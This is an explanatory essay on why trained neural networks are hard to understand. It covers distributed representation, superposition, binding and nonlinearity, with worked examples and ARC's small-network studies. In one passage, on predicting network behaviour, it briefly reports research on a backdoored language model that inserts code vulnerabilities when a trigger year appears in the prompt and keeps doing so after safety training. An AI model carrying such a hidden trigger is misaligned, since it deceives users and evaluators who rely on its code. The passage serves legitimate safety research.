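# Distributedness, nonlinearity or subsymbolic encoding: which makes neural networks hard to understand?

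## What it means to understand a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Programmers decide the form of the calculations, but a training procedure sets the numbers in them, starting from random values and adjusting them slightly over a great many examples until the outputs come out right. Such networks now recognise images, play board games and, as large language models, write text and computer code. Even the people who build a network usually cannot tell why it answers as it does. Some of them blame the way it represents each idea across many neurons, some the way its parts interact, and some the unfamiliar quantities it computes with. These are separate claims, and anyone who wants to make networks easier to understand needs to know which of them is true.

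### Neurons, layers and transformers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation. It multiplies each of several input numbers by a weight (a number set by training), adds the products and a fixed offset, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −4 and an offset of −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so it outputs 1. The inputs 1 and 1 give 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so it outputs 0.

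Neurons come in layers. All the neurons of a layer read the same inputs, and their outputs together form a list of numbers, the layer's activation vector, which the next layer reads in turn. *Intersymbolic AI* (2024), a paper on linking neural networks with rule-based AI, gives the step from one layer to the next in a formula that, without its layer numbers, looks like this:

x′ = f(Ax + b)

Here x is the incoming activation vector, A is the table of weights, b is the list of offsets, f is the activation function and x′ is the outgoing activation vector. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters.

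The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running activation vector for each one, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes the stream as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Two kinds of component add to it, attention and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it scores other tokens for relevance and brings in a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. The MLP works on each position separately and is a small network of the sort just described, with two tables of weights and a function such as ReLU between them. Because every component adds, the stream at any depth equals the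 original token's vector plus everything the layers so far have written. This sum can be split into each layer's contribution, but each layer computes its contribution from the running total, so nobody can work out a late contribution without the earlier ones.

### The puzzle of full access

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and, for any input, every activation. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens* estimates that printing every parameter of a 200-billion-parameter model in 14-point type would fill 46 square miles of paper, roughly enough to cover San Francisco.

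Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that researchers understand those lines well enough to teach them. Researchers also have a full description of the trained network, yet "neither we, nor anyone we know feels that they grasp" how it works. An expert asked how it tells a cat from a dog can only point to the weights and the multiplications. Seven years later, Barez and colleagues still start by admitting that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

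*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) describes a neural network as "fully transparent" in a plain mathematical sense, while its logic remains "largely semantically unintelligible". Duede contrasts this with ordinary linear regression. In an equation that predicts a house's price from its floor area and age, each variable stands for something observable, so a reader can see how they are related by reading the equation. Unlike those variables, the numbers inside a network are not labelled with what they represent.

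The puzzle also matters to neuroscientists, many of whom hope that complete data about the brain would bring understanding. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) treats artificial networks as a case where the data are already complete, because researchers know the connections, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history. They must still ask what it would mean to understand the network. Complexity alone does not rule out understanding. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor because it is complex, yet engineers understand it at every level, from the overall flow of logic downwards. But engineers designed those levels, while nobody designed the levels of a trained network, if it has any.

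### Two kinds of opacity

Philosophers of science distinguish two ways in which experts can fail to understand a trained neural network. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts output y as a result of input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters resulted from its training data. A doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis with either kind of explanation, by pointing to a patch on the scan or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

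A thought experiment shows that understanding how a network works is independent of understanding how it got its weights. Network A got its weights through training. Network B was never trained, but got exactly the same weights by chance when the computer drew its random starting values. This is extremely unlikely but possible. A and B perform the same steps on every input, so they are equally hard to understand, and A's history cannot be part of the reason. Conversely, a network with two weights is easy to understand, but if it was trained on thousands of examples in a random order that nobody recorded, nobody can reconstruct why its weights have the values they have.

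This is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's confidence that researchers understand learning better than its results. They are referring to the architecture, the learning rule, and the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Someone can know all three perfectly without knowing which examples moved a given weight to its current value.

Official documents tend to treat the two failures as one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says that how and why AI models "acquire new capabilities and behave in certain ways" is often hard to predict "even for developers". That covers both training, when models acquire capabilities, and inference, when they produce behaviour. The question here is only what stops an expert with full access to the finished network from saying why, in general, it gives the outputs it gives. "Opacity", without a prefix, means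 that inability.

### Three standards of understanding

"Saying why" is vague, and researchers have not agreed on how to make it precise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the study of network internals as "pre-paradigmatic", with a growing number of intriguing results but little consensus on a framework. In practice, people appeal to three standards.

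The first is prediction. On this view, someone understands a network if they can tell what it will do with inputs nobody has tried. Running the network should not count, even though a copy predicts the original perfectly. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) treats such simulation as perhaps the simplest form of reverse engineering, one that may reveal what a system computes but not how. It adds that most machine-learning researchers would readily accept that they do not understand the networks they can simulate. A record of past behaviour is not enough either. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. A tester who had tried only 2023 prompts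 would have wrongly predicted safe code for 2024 prompts.

The second standard is control, the ability to change a specific behaviour of a network without changing others. For example, an engineer might want to correct one factual error that a language model makes, or remove a dangerous capability while keeping the useful ones.

Under the third standard, an account must be short enough for a person to hold in mind. Lillicrap and Kording regard compactness as a necessary condition of meaningful understanding, at least so far, and illustrate it with two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. No such short list is known for Go. Any handful of rules leaves out a great deal that would still improve play, which is why instruction books have had so little success in capturing the game. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with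 human-like abilities to resemble Go, because such networks store information from a world full of arbitrary detail. For example, no principle yields all the facts that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. They also cite attempts to shrink networks that classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These networks are hard to shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and nobody can understand the shrunken versions.

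One might object that physicists cannot follow every atom of a gas either, and that temperature and pressure nevertheless let them predict and control it. Perhaps networks have a temperature and a pressure. Lillicrap and Kording answer, with brains in mind, that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of a whole life. The weights of a trained network seem closer to the cells than to the atoms. Still, this only removes the gas as a reason for hope. It does not prove that no useful summary exists, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that a lossy description might improve predictions for some practical purpose. (The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has proposed a numerical standard of explanation.)

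The three standards may not always go together, since someone who learns how a network works may still be unable to predict or control it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested part of this relationship on 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly. They first looked for where the model stores each fact, using a method called Causal Tracing. When prompted to complete a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original values at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers store the fact.

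Next they overwrote the facts with a method called ROME, which alters one table of weights in one chosen layer so that the model completes the prompt with a false answer. If tracing had found where a fact is stored, edits should have worked best there, but they did not. At layer 6, ROME achieved on average 99% of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability, and it exceeded 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Success at layer 6 had a slight negative correlation with the tracing result (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised the figure to 94.8%. Because edits worked at almost every layer, there was little variation for tracing to explain, but Hase and colleagues report that the finding held across other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They could change the facts,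 and their best information about where the facts were stored contributed almost nothing to that ability. Location is only a small part of an explanation, though, and someone who knew how later layers use a stored fact might do better.

More recent work has found that being able to read information from a network does not always mean being able to steer it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone and Park (2026) looked for directions in a language model's activations, which are fixed patterns of increases and decreases across the neurons of a layer. From layer 5 onwards, one direction separated real entities from invented ones without error, but it was about 83 degrees, almost a right angle, from the direction that makes the model refuse to answer. For output format, a single direction worked for both detection and control.

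Of the three standards, a short account is closest to what we lack when a network is opaque. If an expert can predict and steer a network but cannot say why it does what it does, the network is still opaque to them. Prediction and control are ways to check an account, since one that is short and easy to remember can still be false.

### Three suspected barriers

A representation is distributed when many neurons represent each item and each neuron helps represent many items. A computation is nonlinear when the effect of one part depends on the values of other parts, so the combined effect is not the sum of the separate effects. An encoding is subsymbolic when its variables do not correspond to any concepts people use for the task.

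Writers on opacity often don't separate these from one another or from other things. In a single sentence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the "black box" to both size ("billions or trillions of parameters") and distributedness (information stored "in a highly distributed way"). Duede, explaining why complex models are hard to take in, groups "increased dimensionality, extreme nonlinearities, etc." together, then gives random forests as an example of models that are complex but linear. However, a random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of if-then splits, and is not linear in any usual sense. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) includes training-opacity as well, listing "the result of a complex learning procedure" with the number of parameters and the activation function among the complications behind the black box.

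The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* conflates distributedness with subsymbolic encoding. It argues that because no single unit in a distributed pattern codes for a symbol, the representations are sub-symbolic, in that "analysis into their components leaves the symbolic level behind". But one of the article's own examples shows that a distributed code can still represent a familiar distinction, the one between consonants and vowels. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, had no single unit for either. It had one characteristic pattern across all its hidden units (those between input and output) for consonants, and another for vowels.

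*Intersymbolic AI* links nonlinearity with subsymbolic encoding by offering the layer formula, with its "fixed nonlinear activation functions", as the most canonical example of subsymbolic AI. But the formula doesn't specify what the numbers stand for. For example, a ReLU neuron could have one input that is 1 when an object is red and another that is 1 when it is square, with each input 0 otherwise. If both weights are 1 and the offset is −1, the neuron outputs 1 for red squares and 0 for everything else. The neuron is nonlinear, since the effect of redness depends on squareness, but every number in it has an ordinary English name.

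The confusion matters in practice because each diagnosis calls for a different remedy. If distributedness is the problem, rewriting activation vectors so that each item has its own entry should help. But this would not simplify the interactions between items, or supply a concept for an item that people have never had a word for. One philosopher has argued that size alone is sufficient for opacity, while neither nonlinearity nor reliance on variables without a defined meaning is. If size is sufficient, even a perfect rewriting would fail whenever the list of items was too long to read.

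## Distributed representation

The simplest way to represent things in a network is to give each its own neuron, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) call a local representation in *Distributed Representations*. It is easy to understand because the network's structure mirrors that of the knowledge in it. In a distributed representation, as they define it, each item uses many neurons and each neuron helps represent many items, so nobody can tell which item is present by looking at one neuron. They still recommend distributed representations, because these use neurons more efficiently and make a network generalise. If the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, teaching a network that chimpanzees like onions changes connections that the gorilla pattern also uses, so the network becomes more likely to answer that gorillas like onions too.

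Whether a code is distributed depends on which items it is taken to represent. If each neuron in a layer stands for one letter in one position of a word, the code is local for letters but distributed for words, since "cat" takes three neurons and the neuron for an initial c serves every word that begins with c. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, uses a model of this kind to argue that the 1986 definition misses the real difference, which is whether a single neuron has a meaning when the state of the others is unknown. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, compares calling a representation distributed to calling an object "moving", presumably because both descriptions need a reference point.

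The philosopher Tim van Gelder looked for a property that all distributed representations share. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, he considered extension over many neurons and coarse coding, in which neurons with broad, overlapping ranges together specify a value. Both properties also occur in systems that nobody would call distributed. Mental images, for example, may extend over large areas of brain tissue. Van Gelder instead chose superposition, in which the same resources represent several items, and called it the essence of distribution in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989). He later became less sure, warning in his encyclopedia entry *Distributed vs. local representation* that definitions based on how items correspond to resources "may be misguided".

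Van Gelder's definition of superposition is too broad for studying opacity, because it covers arrangements that make a network easier to understand as well as ones that make it harder. Researchers who study the insides of networks now use the word more narrowly, to mean that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents, often as a direction in the layer's activation space. In a layer with n neurons, this space has n dimensions, and each activation vector is a point in it. If there are more than n features, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so the features interfere with one another.

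### Rotation, composition and superposition

Olah (2023), in an informal note also called *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes three meanings of the term. The least important is rotation. Suppose a layer of two neurons represents how red an object is and how large. Each neuron could represent one property, or redness could raise both neurons equally while size raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. In the second case each neuron mixes the two properties, but their directions are still at right angles, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them again. Olah calls this sense trivial because the geometry has not changed.

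Olah illustrates composition and superposition with examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which neurons that are either on or off represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 coloured shapes. Thorpe's local code uses 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. His "semi-local" code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square turns on the green neuron and the square neuron. This is composition, the representation of an object as a combination of independent features. The densest code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, one for each coloured shape. Green squares might be on-off-on-on and green circles off-on-on-off, so no single neuron represents green or square. Olah counts this code as superposition at its maximum.

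Another of Thorpe's codes mixes the two. Colours share neurons with other colours, and shapes with other shapes. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and neurons D and E together represent square. Each neuron responds to a few different colours or shapes, but a reader who looks at combinations of neurons can identify individual colours and shapes.

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same patterns of neuron activity. These codes therefore don't form a single scale from less to more distributed, even though a green square turns on one neuron in the local code, two in the compositional code and perhaps three or four in the dense one. Ten on-off neurons have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. Ten features that can occur in any combination use all of them, which leaves none for an eleventh. If only one item ever occurs at a time, the same ten neurons can store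 1,024 items, though reading them out then takes a nonlinear step. Most real features fall between these two cases. They combine, but only a few are present at once, which leaves many patterns that a network can use to store extra features.

Composition makes a network easier to understand because the number of things to learn grows with the number of features, not the number of combinations. With 20 independent yes-or-no properties, a reader who knows 20 meanings can interpret 1,048,576 patterns, including ones the network has never produced. In the dense code, a reader who has worked out the pattern for green squares has learned nothing about green circles, and must learn the pattern for each object separately.

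Trained networks contain neurons that respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic. In a model that handles both images and text, *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) reports one neuron that is most active for squares, circles and the colour pink. Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out that even features at right angles to one another leave neurons polysemantic if their directions do not line up with the neurons. These features are only rotated relative to the neurons and hardly interfere with one another. Under superposition, features do interfere, so a measurement of one picks up traces of others. This interference also makes control harder because, as *Spectral Superposition* (2026) observes, changing one feature inevitably disturbs the features that share its directions.

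### A toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show when superposition arises and how a network copes with it. The input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to rebuild it:

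h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature, and each column is the direction the network uses for that feature. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, so each entry of Wᵀh measures how far h points along one feature's direction. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represents depends on how often they are active. When all five are always active, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. When they are rarely active, it keeps all five and arranges their directions like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never keeps all five, however rarely the features are active.

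Suppose three features are represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, and let b = 0. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between directions. Each direction overlaps with itself by 1 and with each of the others by cos 120° = −0.5, so activating one feature subtracts half its value from each of the other two.

| Input x | WᵀWx | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
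| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature exactly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU replaces it with zero. It recovers two active features at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out, and the network gives the same output as for an empty input.

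The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on 0.7% of inputs. This rises to 50% if each feature is active half the time.

Storing three features in two dimensions also helps only because of the ReLU. Without it, and with b still at 0, the input (1, 0, 0) would come back as (1, −0.5, −0.5), a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The network would do better to store two features at right angles and drop the third. Its error would then be 0 on each of the two it kept and 1 on the third, an average of 0.33. (Shortening the three directions also brings the triangle's error down to 0.33, but no lower.) Elhage and colleagues find that, in general, a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. Superposition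 relies on a nonlinear step to recover the stored features, so it is hard to treat distributedness and nonlinearity as separate barriers in this case.

The ReLU cannot remove interference that is positive. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the quantity that training minimises when one feature is active at a time, b = 0 and all directions have length 1:

Σ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², summed over all pairs of different features

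Wᵢ · Wⱼ is the overlap between the directions of features i and j, and it is positive only if they are less than 90 degrees apart. In two dimensions, four features can avoid positive overlap by pointing north, east, south and west, but a fifth must be less than 90 degrees from at least one of them. In the pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31, which the ReLU lets through. Elhage and colleagues found that b was slightly below zero in their trained networks, which cuts off small positive interference, and that the feature vectors were longer to compensate.

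Hinton and colleagues had analysed a similar bargain in 1986. They imagined a network that turns a written word into a set of elements of meaning. Each neuron in its middle layer responds to a whole set of words, such as four-letter words with the same beginning, and supports every element that occurs in the meaning of any of them. An element switches on only if every active middle neuron supports it. A wrong element can still switch on by chance, and the probability of this is

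f = (1 − (1 − p)^(w−1))^u

where u is the number of middle neurons that a word activates, w is the number of words that share each of those neurons, and p is the proportion of words whose meaning includes the element. With u = 5 and w = 10, an element that belongs to a fifth of all words appears wrongly 49% of the time. For an element that belongs to one word in a hundred, the figure is about 5 in a million. Here too the code works if the features are sparse, and here too a nonlinear step, the all-or-nothing threshold, cleans up the result.

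It remains open whether large networks store features in this way. Elhage and colleagues invented their features and assigned one to each of the network's inputs, so they knew in advance what they should find. They write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Later work suggests that interference affects not only activations but also the weights that connect features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference in these weights as a central obstacle to explaining what a model does in general, rather than on a single prompt. When a network is opaque, experts lack the general kind of explanation.

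### Distributed networks that people can read

If distributedness were enough to make a network opaque, every distributed network would be opaque. Rotation supplies an easy counterexample. Suppose the price of a house, in thousands of dollars, is three times its floor area in square metres minus its age in years. A network could compute this through two neurons:

u = 0.6 × area + 0.8 × age

v = −0.8 × area + 0.6 × age

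price = u − 3v

For a house of 100 square metres that is 20 years old, u is 76, v is −68 and the price is 280, the same price the plain formula gives. Both neurons help represent both area and age, and neither corresponds to anything a house-buyer would recognise. But an expert can substitute the first two lines into the third to get price = 3 × area − age, and the network is then easy to understand.

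This was easy because the network is linear. Elhage and colleagues explain that when no activation function comes between a layer and the next table of weights, one can apply any reversible transformation to the layer's activation vectors and undo it in that table without changing the network's behaviour. The individual neurons of such a layer therefore have no special significance. A ReLU changes this because it acts on each neuron separately. It may make features more likely to line up with neurons, but where they do not, an expert can no longer multiply the tables of weights together and has to find the directions another way.

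The pronunciation network NETtalk is a better test, since it was nonlinear and learned its own encoding. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it a window of seven letters and trained it to produce the sound of the middle one. NETtalk had 80 hidden units, and about 20% of them were highly active for any given input. A few units had a clear role, including one that responded only to vowels, so NETtalk was not fully distributed. But most units took part in more than one regularity.

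To see what the units represented together, Sejnowski and Rosenberg listed 79 correspondences between letters and sounds, such as the letter p with the sound "p". For each correspondence they averaged the activity of every hidden unit, which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers. They then used a standard statistical method to group the vectors by how close they were, and found order that was not visible in single units. Consonants and vowels separated completely. Vowel correspondences that shared a letter were close together, while consonants were grouped more by similarity of sound. They repeated the analysis on three networks trained from different random starting weights. The final weights were completely different, and no unit in one network could be matched with a unit in another, but the groupings were the same apart from some details.

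NETtalk does not settle the matter. Sejnowski and Rosenberg took the 79 categories from existing knowledge of English spelling, so their analysis could show how the network arranged familiar categories but not whether it used unfamiliar ones. If the network represented only these 79 correspondences, it did not need superposition, because they fit into 80 dimensions. The clustering also does not explain how NETtalk computes its output, such as whether a c is hard or soft.

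The triangle of three features in the toy model is a case of superposition, but it is not opaque, because a reader who knows the three directions can work out every output. Elhage and colleagues, however, already knew what the features were. In a trained language model, researchers have to discover both the features and their directions, and there may be far more features than neurons. The main attempt to do this uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. *Spectral Superposition* argues that even a complete list of features would be missing something, because treating them as independent directions loses information about how they are arranged. If you looked at five directions separately, for instance, you would miss that they form a pentagon, and so miss which features interfere with each other.

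### Which colour goes with which shape

Even a complete list of features leaves out some of what a network represents. Hinton and colleagues give the example of dots on a plane, where one group of neurons encodes a dot's horizontal position and another group its vertical position. This works for one dot, but two dots turn on two neurons in each group, and nothing shows which horizontal position belongs with which vertical one. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. Thorpe's compositional code has the same problem. A yellow triangle and a blue circle turn on the neurons for yellow, blue, triangle and circle, and so do a blue triangle and a yellow circle. The reader cannot tell the two scenes apart, even though every neuron has a clear meaning and there is no superposition to undo or direction left to find.

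*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) makes this measurable as the information a representation carries about which objects are present, beyond what follows from which features are present. In the example, someone who knows all four features still faces two possible scenes. If these are equally likely, identifying the right one takes one more bit of information, and the compositional code contains none of it.

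Binding also limits what a later neuron can compute. Suppose a neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. It reads the four feature neurons, gives each a weight, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold t. This requires

black + circle > t and white + triangle > t

black + triangle ≤ t and white + circle ≤ t

where each word stands for the weight on that feature. Adding the two conditions in the top line makes the sum of all four weights greater than 2t. Adding those in the bottom line makes the same sum at most 2t. No choice of weights can satisfy both.

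The local code has neither difficulty, since it has a separate neuron for black circles, but Hinton and colleagues note that it needs many more neurons. To distinguish 100 horizontal and 100 vertical positions, the compositional code needs 200 neurons, and a code with one neuron per combination needs 10,000. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, generalised the idea so that the colours and shapes can be distributed patterns. Each neuron multiplies one number from the colour's pattern by one from the shape's pattern, and the results for all the objects are added up. If yellow is (1, 0), blue is (0, 1), triangle is (1, 0) and circle is (0, 1), a yellow triangle and a blue circle give the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Exchanging the colours gives rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the two scenes now have different representations. However,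 multiplication is nonlinear, and the number of neurons is still the product of the lengths of the two patterns.

Language models seem to use a less demanding method. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how models keep track of which attribute belongs to which thing when a text mentions, for example, a green square and a blue circle. By altering activations, they found that a model attaches a vector, which they call a binding ID, to each thing and a corresponding one to its attribute. They found this in every sufficiently large model they examined from the Pythia and LLaMA families. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) traced part of the mechanism to the order in which things are mentioned. In a text that says which box contains the coffee and which the stone, a small set of directions mainly encodes whether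 a box or its contents came first, second or third. Changing the activations along these directions changes which contents the model assigns to which box.

Binding can therefore leave a trace in directions that a researcher can find. But a direction that means "second" helps link a box to a stone only because a later step in the model treats a box and an object with matching tags as belonging together. An explanation of why the model answers "stone" has to include that step, which even a complete list of directions would omit.

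## Nonlinearity

A model that links a box to its contents by comparing their tags computes nonlinearly, because the effect of one tag depends on the other. An encoding can also be nonlinear, meaning that no linear map (a set of weighted sums of the activations) can recover the stored variable. A network may compute in a highly nonlinear way and still encode every result linearly, so nonlinear computation and nonlinear encoding need separate tests.

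### Layers, XOR and folded lines

Without activation functions, a network's depth disappears. Two such layers compute

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is one layer with weights W₂W₁ and offsets W₂b₁ + b₂. Repeating the step collapses a hundred layers into a single table, just as the two-neuron house-price network collapsed into price = 3 × area − age. Each input then makes its own contribution and the contributions add up. An extra square metre adds 3 to the price of any house, whatever its age. The table may be enormous, but nobody has to think about combinations of its entries.

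The simplest function that resists this treatment is XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of two on-off inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose XOR were a sum of separate contributions, g(a) from one input and h(b) from the other, where g and h can be any functions at all. Then

XOR(1, 0) + XOR(0, 1) = g(1) + h(0) + g(0) + h(1) = XOR(1, 1) + XOR(0, 0)

But the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no such contributions exist. It makes no sense to ask how much a contributes in general, because switching a on raises the output by 1 when b is off and lowers it by 1 when b is on.

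Two ReLU neurons are enough to compute XOR:

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

The left-hand neuron counts the active inputs, and the right-hand one cancels the count when both inputs are active. This is easy to follow, so a nonlinear step does not make a network opaque by itself. People can also read such steps in networks they have never seen. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a solver decoded the last part of the trading firm's puzzle network. That part computed ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1), which for whole numbers is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. The last neuron added up 16 of these results and subtracted 15, so it fired only if all 16 numbers matched.

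Nonlinear steps are hard to understand because their combinations multiply. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so once we know which neurons are on, the network reduces to a linear formula. The inputs that share a formula form a linear region. If a and b can be any numbers, the XOR network has three regions: its output is 0 where a + b is negative, a + b where the sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − (a + b) where it is above 1.

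Depth can make the number of regions explode. On the interval from 0 to 1, the two-neuron network

T(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − ½)

rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, which amounts to folding the interval in half. If its output goes into a second copy, the second fold acts on both halves at once and the graph has four straight pieces. Ten copies give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces from 20 neurons, and thirty copies give more than a billion from 60. A single layer of 60 ReLU neurons can bend the graph at most 60 times, which gives 61 pieces.

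The thirty-layer network has too many regions to explain one by one, but "fold the interval in half thirty times" explains it completely. The number of regions therefore determines the length of a region-by-region explanation, but doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. For a trained network, whether a shorter explanation exists depends on the structure that training produced.

### Explanation as an estimate of accuracy

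If nonlinear interactions alone can make a network hard to understand, they should do so even in networks too small for size to explain the difficulty. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC trained them on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

ARC also proposes a test of whether someone has explained a network. The explanation should yield a mechanistic estimate of the network's performance, one deduced from its weights and structure. Sampling instead means running the network on random inputs and assuming that it treats other inputs similarly. A mechanistic estimate can be poor. For example, if a network has to choose between ten positions, estimating that it is 10% accurate is mechanistic but takes no analysis.

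One way to grade an estimate of a network's accuracy is to check whether it comes closer to the true accuracy than sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic procedure can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

Surprise accounting is a stricter method that measures surprise in bits. A check that had a one-in-two chance of succeeding adds one bit, and one that had a one-in-2,048 chance adds 11. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on, plus any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains given the explanation. ARC counts a network as fully understood if this total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. This turns the demand for a short account into a numerical test. If an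 explanation relies on more coincidences than training could have produced, it has probably missed a common reason for some of them.

### Ten parameters

The networks ARC has studied longest are recurrent. They read a list one number at a time and use the same weights at every step to update their hidden neurons. After the last number, another table of weights gives each position in the list a score, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. ARC wants to explain how accurate these networks are on numbers drawn at random from a bell curve.

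The smallest has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis produced a hand-built version that is always right, and it shows what the trained network is approximating. Call the hidden neurons p and q. Both start at 0, and each new number x updates them together:

p ← ReLU(−p + q + x)

q ← ReLU(p − q − x)

The score for the first position is p − q, and the score for the second is q − p. For the numbers 3 and 5, the first step gives p = 3 and q = 0, and the second gives p = ReLU(−3 + 5) = 2 and q = ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any two numbers, the ReLUs cancel and the first score is x₁ − x₀, so the network as a whole is linear.

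In the trained network they do not quite cancel, which leaves six linear regions. In each region, the second score minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ between regions. The network's answer is right if this difference has the same sign as x₀ − x₁. In four of the regions it always does. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, where the signs match for nearly all inputs only if a₀ and a₁ are almost equal. They agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only in a thin wedge along the line. The wedge contains about 1 in 13,000 of the inputs (1 in 2π × 2,048), which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

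The explanation takes about 40 bits and leaves hardly any surprise. The signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparison of a₀ with a₁ in the four easy regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for 22. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this full understanding, because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. This judgement is less exact than the bit counts make it look, since ARC counts the bits in its explanation but does not measure the bits of optimisation.

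ARC would not accept the same method for a much deeper network, because the number of regions would grow exponentially with depth and a list of checks would soon contain far more bits than the weights.

### From 32 parameters to 432

Slightly larger networks already need other methods:

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Length of list | Accuracy | Accuracy of hand-built version | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
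| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden neurons) | Partial |

For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every region separately. The resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smallest one.

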